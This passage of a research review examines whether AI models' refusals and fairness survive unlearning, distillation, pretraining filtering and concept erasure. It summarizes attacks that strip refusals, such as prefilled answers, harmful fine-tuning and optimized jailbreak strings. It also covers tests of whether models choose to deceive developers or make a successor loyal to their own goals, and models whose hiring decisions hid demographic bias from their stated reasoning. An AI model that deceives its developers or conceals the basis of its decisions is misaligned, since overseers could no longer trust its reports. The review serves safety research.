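This objective is closer to removing harm recognition than RMU is, because it weakens the signal that marks a text as toxic. It also improved conduct in the narrow sense that the models wrote less abuse. If the models had also become worse at recognizing abuse, the result would look like a small example of the reverse direction. But Atil and colleagues scored only the text that the models wrote, and their retain loss discouraged changes to how the models processed ordinary text, so the models may still have been able to distinguish toxic text from ordinary text. A model can also avoid abusive language all the time without recognizing abuse. If it no longer registers the hostility in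 a prompt, it may be less likely to continue in the same tone.

### Refusals that spread

Unlearning one kind of refusal can weaken others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, removed refusals on one topic from two chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, and checked what happened on six others. They collected 620 to 700 prompts that the models refused and trained them to make those refusals less likely. The loss, called negative preference optimization, is

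*L* = −(2/*β*) E[log *σ*(−*β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*)/*π*₀(*y*|*x*)))]

where *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to refusal *y* after prompt *x*, *π*₀ is the original model's probability, *β* is a positive constant, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once a refusal has become much less likely than it was, the loss is close to zero and stops pushing, which helps protect the model from general damage.

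The share of requests that each model refused changed as follows:

| | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Mistral, safety refusals unlearned | 10% | 37% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen, original | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% |
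| Qwen, safety refusals unlearned | 13% | 18% | 62% | 71% |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly contained effects, but unlearning refusals on the broad "safety" topic removed most of the cybersecurity refusals too. Safety unlearning also made the models' refusals less selective, beyond any shift in their overall willingness to refuse. Mushtaq and colleagues recorded refusals of benign prompts, which allows a rough calculation of *d′*, a measure of how well refusals distinguish the safety prompts from the benign ones. After safety unlearning, *d′* fell from about 1.8 to 0.1 in Mistral and from 2.0 to 0.3 in Qwen. The two sets of prompts came from different sources, so the exact values mean little, but both drops are large. The study did not test whether the models could still recognize harm, so it isn't a clear case of the forward direction.

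Topics with similar internal representations seemed to be affected together. At layer 5 of the original Mistral, the cybersecurity vector most resembled the activations for safety prompts, and the safety vector overlapped with every other topic. This matches the spread in the table, but it is a correlation based on two interventions. If topics share knowledge of harm in a similar way, removing it for one could also weaken the model's recognition of harm in others.

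The researchers partly repaired the damage by adding refusals on the other topics to a retain set. After safety unlearning with this addition, Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5%, slightly above their original level, but its bias refusals reached only 56.5%. If researchers remove a model's knowledge of harm while training it on examples of refusal, it may still refuse because it relearned the behavior, not because the behavior survived.

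### Distillation into a fresh model

Researchers disagree about how much unlearning removes knowledge and how much it only hides it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure in safety applications. Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities, may avoid this failure. A student that starts from random weights has no hidden knowledge of its own, and it may copy the teacher's behavior without acquiring the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights.

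Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested how much a model unlearns when it is trained only to match another model's behavior. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, until their outputs nearly matched the oracle's. When the researchers trained both students on Korean, the first learned it quickly, while the second learned about as slowly as the oracle. The students had behaved almost identically before this, so the difference must have come from knowledge left in the first student's weights. The same pattern appeared when the skill to keep was addition and subtraction and the skill to remove was multiplication and division.

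In practice there is no oracle to copy, so they next used teachers that had been through ordinary unlearning. Students that started from random weights relearned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen it. Results depended on the quality of the teacher, and RMU worked less well on arithmetic, where it had left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method.

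Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing the damaged copy by distillation. At its strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% of the computing power. Their test on WMDP used a much milder version, which shrank the weights of Google's Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, added no noise, and used very little text for the repair. The resulting model resisted relearning better than one that had only been through unlearning, but it lost about five points on general knowledge, and other methods achieved a similar balance. The evidence for training from scratch therefore comes mainly from small models and from skills that are easy to separate.

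A teacher that never writes Korean gives its student no examples of it, but one that refuses to help poisoners and helps gardeners shows the student which requests are harmful every time it answers. To copy this behavior on new requests, the student must learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The limit on survival implies that this requires some information about harm or about cues that go along with it.

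Distillation could more plausibly separate conduct from explicit moral judgment. The teacher would have to refuse harmful requests as usual but be unable to say that poisoning is wrong or explain why. Nobody seems to have built such a teacher. The distillation text would also have to be chosen carefully, because the ordinary pretraining text that Lee, Foote and colleagues used is full of moral content. A student that learned to predict stories and news reports from it could pick up moral judgments that the teacher never stated when asked.

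It would also be hard to confirm that the student lacked the knowledge. Slow relearning was good evidence that a student lacked Korean, because little in English helps a model learn it. A student that quickly learned to make moral judgments might still have hidden knowledge from the distillation, or it might have worked out the judgments from what it knew about people. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare it with a model that had never read moral text.

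## Models trained without harmful text

No published study appears to have trained a language model on text free of moral content. But researchers have left out other kinds of text, including online abuse, medical text, material on biological threats and stories about misbehaving AI, and some then tried to teach the resulting models good conduct. In pretraining filtering, developers use a classifier or a list of keywords to find text on a subject and delete it before training starts.

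Filtering the training data is the cleanest available way to keep a piece of knowledge out of a model, because the weights never hold a copy that later training could bring back. *Deep Ignorance* reports on models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list about biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat text, over ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

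Filtering answers a slightly different question from erasure or unlearning, however. A model that never read about a subject may never form the concept, so it has no earlier good behavior that could survive the loss. Developers have to teach the behavior afterwards, to a model that lacks the knowledge. If they succeed, the behavior doesn't need that knowledge. If they fail, the conclusion is weaker, since a model might need the knowledge to learn the behavior but not to keep it. (People normally need to hear a language to learn to speak it, but adults who go deaf can still talk.)

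As with distillation, the teaching can also put some of the knowledge back, because examples of refusal show the model which requests are harmful.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such filtering affects a model's behavior after post-training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch, each on the same amount of C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, in proportions from 0 to 25%.

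The researchers expected the toxic training text to help because of how networks store concepts. A network must represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts' directions must lie close together. The researchers measured a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns, rare patterns were the most entangled, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement toward that of the other patterns. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction will probably overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it will disturb those concepts too.

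In the real models, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference was clearer at the top of the range, where the 4chan model had more heads with unusually accurate probes.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activations of the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity as the model generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the better of two answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups.

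| Treatment | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model.

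Steering acts through the model's representation of toxicity, so a better representation would account for part of the steering result. That makes the result weak evidence about whether a model needs the representation to behave well on its own. DPO is a fairer test because it isn't given a toxicity direction, and the 4chan model still scored 11 points lower after DPO. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was less than two points.

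Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of text optimized to get an answer. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a small difference for 200 requests.

These results favor the view that good conduct collapses without value knowledge, because conduct was harder to improve in the model that had read less abusive text. But that model had lost little of its knowledge of toxicity, since probes could detect it almost as well as before. The experiment is better evidence that good conduct depends on how prominently a model represents harm than that good conduct fails when a model doesn't represent harm at all.

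### Training on only the safest text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered more broadly. They scored web text for potential harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by a short round of training on school math problems. Harmless training like this often makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with.

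| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training the model only on the safest text thus made it somewhat less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

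The evidence for this is weaker than it may appear from the table. Before the math training, the standard model and the model with the full set of safety measures both refused nearly all harmful requests, so the figures measure how well refusal lasts more than whether a model can learn it. Keeping only the safest text also reduces a model's factual knowledge and variety, as the researchers acknowledge, and either loss could affect how well the effects of post-training last. And because the rate covers only harmful requests, the five-point rise could come from the model becoming more likely to answer any request.

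The larger effects came from restoring knowledge of harm in a different form. One rewritten text turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The moral education data presented similar lessons as articles. The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their own figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. They added the materials cumulatively, so the figures also don't show what moral education would do alone.

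In a further version, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe pretraining text, and the attack success rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in post-training. A model that learns early which text is harmful seems to keep its refusals better, but this advantage doesn't hold against every attack. *Deep Ignorance* tested variants of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues and found that the variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models.

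### Refusing the unfamiliar

The best evidence that value-consistent behavior can survive the removal of value knowledge comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters with three kinds of filter. Document filtering dropped every document a classifier judged medical. Token masking left medical words in the text but never trained the model to predict them. Token removal replaced those words with a blank placeholder, so the model never read them.

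Filtering tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents because medical content is scattered. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in the documents that the classifier would have dropped were unrelated to medicine. Token removal also reduced the model's ability to predict medical text far more than document filtering did. An unfiltered model could have matched the largest token-removal model's predictions of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masked tokens listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

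The knowledge was also hard to restore. The token-removal model needed 13 times as much medical text to recover it as an unfiltered model treated with the unlearning method RMU did.

Rathi and Radford then taught the largest models to refuse medical questions. The training examples paired common health questions with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary requests with normal answers. They tested each model on new questions of both kinds:

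- After token removal, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
- After token masking, it refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model, and also left ordinary requests alone.
- After document filtering, it refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

A model with almost no medical knowledge therefore learned to refuse medical questions better than one with a fair amount. Since refusals of ordinary requests did not rise, the model had become better at distinguishing medical questions from ordinary requests, not just more likely to refuse. It is less certain that document filtering failed. In a variant where the models only had to produce a single refusal symbol, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and came close to the unfiltered model.

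Rathi and Radford propose that the token-removal model can refuse without understanding medicine because it only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't, which is easy. This would also account for the results with the other two filters. After document filtering, the model still read many medical words in documents that passed the filter, so those words were not clearly unfamiliar. With masking, the model read medical words as context even though it never had to predict them.

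The researchers checked the explanation with probes. A linear probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. But probes for distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers did substantially worse on token-filtered models than on unfiltered or document-filtered ones. Token-filtered models thus represented whether a text was medical more clearly than which field of medicine it covered. This second test used models with only 61 million parameters, so the larger models that learned to refuse may have represented the differences between fields more clearly.

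Unfamiliarity is a proxy for harm, and it is good enough for some purposes. For example, a developer who wants a model to avoid an entire subject can filter that subject out of the training data and teach the model to decline questions about it.

Unfamiliar wording is a poor substitute for recognizing harm, however. None of the medical questions in the experiment was harmful, and a model that refuses all of them would refuse a worried parent as well as a poisoner. If the explanation is right, the model might also refuse questions about other subjects missing from its training, such as an obscure craft, and miss a harmful request in everyday words. Training the model on medical text would make the words familiar, so the cue would fade just as the model regained its medical knowledge.

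### Facts and propensities

*Deep Ignorance* offers a speculative way to reconcile the two sets of results. Propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests, do not require precise knowledge, and a model may need to understand them to resist them. Scientific and engineering facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents. On this account, filtering should work for facts but may backfire for propensities.

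Filtering made conduct worse or harder to improve in the experiments on abuse and unsafe web text, but it worked well for biological threats and medicine. However, the experiments measured different things. Success on biological threats meant that the model couldn't give the right answer, while success on abuse meant that it held back from something it was able to do. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when researchers supplied it in the prompt, so filtering had kept them from learning that information but had not taught them to hold back from using it.

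Of these studies, only Rathi and Radford's removed facts and then tried to teach restraint, and its results depended heavily on the kind of filter. Document filtering and token removal both targeted medical facts, but one model generalized poorly and the other well. The distinction between facts and propensities doesn't predict this difference.

Familiarity is a better explanation because it also accounts for toxicity. Abusive writing uses mostly ordinary words, which a model also meets in clean text. After toxicity filtering, the model therefore sees few unfamiliar tokens and has to judge what familiar words mean together, a skill the removed text would have taught. If this explanation is right, refusal should be easy to teach when the removed subject has its own vocabulary and hard otherwise. Knowledge of right and wrong has no such vocabulary, so refusal should be hard to teach to a model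 that lacks it.

### Facts that a model can work out

Filtering can also fail for facts. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world in which invented facts link drugs to safe or unsafe outcomes. Forward statements go from a drug to its outcome ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and reverse statements go from an outcome to a drug that produces it. Only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes count as harmful, because they tell a reader how to hurt someone. Forward statements about unsafe outcomes are ordinary warnings about side effects.

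The researchers trained small models on these statements and then taught them to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then tried two attacks. In the first, they wrote the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue. In the second, they gave the model some further harmless training before asking the questions.

| Pretraining data | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds |
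|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All statements about unsafe outcomes removed | near zero | near zero |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row was trained on the statement that drug B leads to heart failure, but not on the reverse wording, that heart failure can be caused by drug B. It had learned from the safe examples how to reverse such statements.

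Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome did prevent this, but it lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. The resulting model still learned to refuse direct requests for unsafe outcomes, although its pretraining data contained none. Its near-zero rates under attack are weaker evidence of good conduct, since it had not learned which drug to name.

### Adding verdicts to the training text

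The last row of the table is Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method Li, Tang and colleagues recommend. They split the training text into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a verdict from a small safety classifier after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. The model therefore learns to judge text throughout pretraining. It continues to produce verdicts on its own writing, so it can stop when a verdict is "Unsafe".

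The method also worked on real text. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, it made both kinds of attack much less successful than they were against a standard model or the model from Maini and colleagues. To test what pretraining contributed, the researchers compared the method with learning to produce verdicts only in post-training. The model trained with the method caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the post-training-only model. The researchers attribute the improvement to a deeper understanding of safety.

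Most of that rise seems to come from the model calling responses unsafe more readily, without getting much better at telling safe from unsafe. Precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. If the test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, the false-alarm rate would have risen from about 1.9% to 4.9%. Discrimination (*d′*) would then be 2.9 without the verdicts in pretraining and 3.0 with them, while the criterion (*c*) would fall from about 0.6 to 0.15. Other proportions of safe and unsafe responses give similarly small differences in *d′*.

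Early practice more clearly improved persistence. When the researchers trained both models on harmful answers, the model that had learned the habit only in post-training soon dropped it, while the one with early practice largely kept it. That result depended on mixing a few of the original examples into the new training data and prompting the model to begin with a verdict. A company can take these precautions only if it controls the training and use of its model. Without them, attacks after harmful training succeeded 79.5% of the time instead of 7%.

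### Examples of good conduct

In one experiment, filtering out text about AI improved a model's behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with science fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000. Two others were trained on the unfiltered text plus millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions, with the systems choosing badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

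The test gave each model a situation and two actions to choose from. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training. Guessing would give 50%.

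| Pretraining data | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but good examples helped far more, and the difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

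The filtered model lost most of what people have written about AI, but it kept everything they have written about honesty, loyalty and betrayal among humans, so this is not quite a case of good conduct without value knowledge. The model could have used that knowledge to identify what was wrong with deceiving its developers, but it lacked the expectation that an AI would deceive them. That may be why filtering improved conduct here and not in the experiments with 4chan and unsafe web text.

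The good examples also taught knowledge and conduct together. Many of them describe an AI that considers the bad option and explain why the AI rejects it. When Tice and colleagues added these examples to the filtered text, the model did about as well as the one trained on the examples and unfiltered text. A model can thus do without most of the natural discussion of AI if it gets a good replacement, but the replacement contains much of the knowledge that the filter removed.

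After post-training, the model trained on extra bad examples also chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model, though more often than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to correct in post-training when the model has been trained on more examples of it, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxicity. The effect depended on when the bad examples came, since some versions given them only late in training stayed worse.

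### Filtering in current models

Developers now combine filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, followed by separate post-training on the principles the model should follow. Beam's developers plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm in later versions.

The Chinese company Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company had cut hacking data before the release. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot removed the data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The model scored 81% on the company's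 test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

The drop is small next to the near-total loss of medical knowledge in Rathi and Radford's models. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skills, and a capable programmer can work out a lot about how to break software from knowing how it runs. The models in MedSafetyWorld worked out which drugs cause harm in much the same way. The test measured only ability, not whether the filtering changed how readily the model refuses to help with an attack.

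## Fairness, where ignorance can help or hurt

A model has to respond to harm to decline harmful requests, but some rules of fairness require ignoring a trait. An employer who treats men and women equally must not let an applicant's gender affect the decision, and having no way of knowing the gender ensures that it doesn't. For a value like this, removing knowledge may produce the right behavior, and researchers developed much of concept erasure for that purpose.

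### Erasing gender from biographies

A common test uses almost 400,000 short web biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios*. A classifier reads each biography without its first sentence, which names the person's occupation, and picks the occupation from a list of 28. One simple classifier recognized 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but only 11.6% of those it identified correctly, so a recruiter relying on it would have made the imbalance worse.

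*LEACE* erased gender from BERT's representation of each biography. For each occupation, it measured the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their true occupation, then combined these differences into one number.

| | Accuracy on occupations | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

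Erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, about two thirds of the improvement disappeared, presumably because the classifier found other features that correlate with gender. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reports a smaller benefit from LEACE on the same 28 occupations. The gap fell from 14.2 to 12.1 points, or to 13.1 after retraining.

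The older method, INLP, held up better under retraining. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used it with a retrained classifier in *Null It Out* and lowered the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, though accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They trained each gender probe on people from a single occupation, which may explain why INLP held up better.

Erasing gender across the whole dataset doesn't directly target this gap. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are surgeons. A classifier with no information about gender must label equal shares of men and women as surgeons, say 30% of each. It can then recognize at most 30 of the 50 male surgeons, but it could recognize all 10 female surgeons. In this case, perfect erasure could create a new gap in recognition. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that making a classifier oblivious to gender is not, in general, the same as meeting other standards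 of fairness.

The improvements seem to come from losing the concept. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tested erasure on three language models and five attributes, and removing random directions instead barely changed the gaps. Erasers are also getting better at removing nonlinear traces. After INLP, a small neural network could still recover the gender associations of words with 85% accuracy, although a linear classifier did no better than chance. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced a method that reduces nonlinear dependence step by step. A newer method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) lowered the accuracy of gender classifiers to about 57% on representations from a DeepSeek model, while a classifier could still identify occupations with 76% accuracy. These methods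 edit one finished representation per biography, which is much easier than erasing a concept throughout a working chatbot.

### Fairness through unawareness

A simpler approach, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete gender from the input. It often fails because other features carry the same information.

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men with equal qualifications apply for a job, and the employer interviews 30% of the women and 60% of the men, whatever their hobbies. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men play netball. A developer then trains a model on these decisions, leaving out gender but keeping hobbies. The employer interviewed 36% of the netball players (24 women and 12 men) and 54% of the others (6 women and 48 men). If the model recommends anyone whose chance of an interview is above 50%, it will recommend everyone who doesn't play netball, which is 80% of the men and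 20% of the women. This gap of 60 percentage points is twice as large as the employer's.

Leaving out gender helped, since the same rule with gender included would have recommended every man and no women. But netball predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so the limit on survival still allows a gap of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60 percentage points, between men and women, and the model reached that maximum.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same problem in real text. After they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the biographies, a classifier could still identify a person's gender with up to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% from guessing. The gender gaps in recognizing occupations shrank, but some remained very large. Removing the strongest proxies one by one may not be enough either. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that several features that each look harmless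 can together reveal a person's group.

### Telling a model to ignore race, or making it unable to use race

Erasing a concept inside a model can block some proxies that survive in the text. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen resumes and told them not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favor of Black and female applicants. The models' explanations didn't reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 resumes where changing the demographic signal had changed its decision.

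The researchers then edited four open models. For race and for gender, they found the direction separating the two groups' average activations. At every word and every layer, they set the activation's component along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The differences fell below 2.5 points in all their tests, and scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the only sign of race in a resume was a college with mostly Black students, such as Morehouse. The researchers had computed the race direction from other texts, so the college probably affected decisions through the model's representation of race. In the netball example above, the proxy works differently, because the model links netball directly to interviews and has no concept of gender to erase.

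In these experiments, removing knowledge produced equal treatment more reliably than an instruction did. This is still a weak example of the reverse direction, because the models lost information about the applicants and presumably still knew that discrimination is wrong. Treating applicants the same regardless of race also requires no information about their race.

### Reading "black" as a color

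Ignorance had the opposite effect in a study of racial stereotypes. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the aligned version that Meta made from it through post-training. The study used 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with an association, for instance that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Implicit prompts listed the two objects and told the model to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or unpleasant and pleasant adjectives.

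The researchers counted how often the model linked "black" with the negative word. An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts, where it can reject the stereotype, and about 50% on the implicit ones, where it has to choose. Alignment lowered explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The aligned model seemed to take the two words as colors. Its implicit bias hardly changed (93.6%) when the researchers told it to consider the words purely as colors, but fell to 38.5% when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead.

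To check this explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether an unnamed word referred to race or color. Their race-blind score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", averaged over layers.

| Source of the activations | Aligned model | Base model |
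|---|---|---|
| Implicit prompts | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| Implicit prompts, described as colors | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Implicit prompts with names | −0.345 | −0.038 |
| Explicit prompts | 0.005 | −0.051 |

The base model represented both meanings about equally. The aligned model leaned toward color when the context was ambiguous, but it could still represent race well when the context included names. The researchers also had the models describe their own activations in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's.

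### Restoring awareness of race

If the aligned model was biased because it did not represent the racial meaning, restoring that meaning should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. Bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Insertions in early layers worked best, and those after layer 18 had little or no effect. This resembles the finding that the layers up to about the middle of Llama's network determine whether it refuses.

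Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked just as well, while training only the last 12 lowered it only to 58.7%. Explicit bias fell too. The models with late layers or all layers trained often failed to give a clear answer, but the early-layer model usually gave one.

Sun and colleagues think that alignment gave the model safeguards against racial stereotypes that work only when the model represents race. If so, this is close to an unplanned test of the reverse direction. Post-training made the model less likely to recognize that a case might involve race, and the appropriate behavior was lost along with that recognition. The model apparently still had the trained disposition, because the same model rejected stereotypes in the explicit prompts and avoided them when it saw names.

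General damage could also make a model lose both recognition and the behavior, but that is unlikely when restoring recognition also improves the behavior. Still, failing to recognize particular cases is quite a narrow loss, and the model may have known as well as ever that racial stereotyping is wrong.

The implicit test may not measure racial bias at all. A model that links the color black with a grenade isn't necessarily stereotyping anyone. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. Using names or inserting activations about race might also lower the score just by removing the color associations, without triggering any safeguard. The 38.5% for names is some evidence against this, since losing the color associations alone wouldn't obviously push the score below 50%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also describes a similar pattern, from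 earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and others, that color can't explain. Models trained with human feedback described African Americans positively when a prompt named the group, but made negative judgments when only a dialect suggested it.

The experiments on restoring awareness also have weaknesses. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so its safeguards were much weaker than the 70B model's to begin with. Some fine-tuning examples mentioned discrimination as well as race, and may have directly taught the model to avoid bias. Inserting activations is the cleaner test, and it left bias well above 50%.

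The model was also biased when it recognized race, linking the white names to the bad words more often than chance. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found a similar bias in hiring decisions when they stated each candidate's demographics. Aligned models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and women 13% more often than men, while base models showed much smaller differences. Aligned models chose disabled candidates 6% less often. Awareness of race may therefore help a model avoid stereotypes but make it treat people less equally.

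### Values that require noticing a difference

Some duties of fairness can't be met without recognizing groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and in half of them the right answer depends on telling groups apart. One question asks which item a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice, so the answer is the cap. A model that couldn't recognize the religious meaning of a hijab would treat the two alike and get this wrong.

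Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, which had nearly perfect scores on existing fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on these questions. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing relevant differences. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither gender was. These prompts only discourage a model from using its knowledge, but erasing that knowledge would rule out the right answers.

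Both effects of ignorance follow from applying the limit on survival to a feature such as race instead of harm. Perfect erasure guarantees that a decision won't depend on the feature, which satisfies a value that forbids such dependence but makes it impossible to satisfy a value that requires it. Selective refusal has to respond to harm, so success in erasing gender or race gives no reason to expect selective refusal to survive the erasure of harm.

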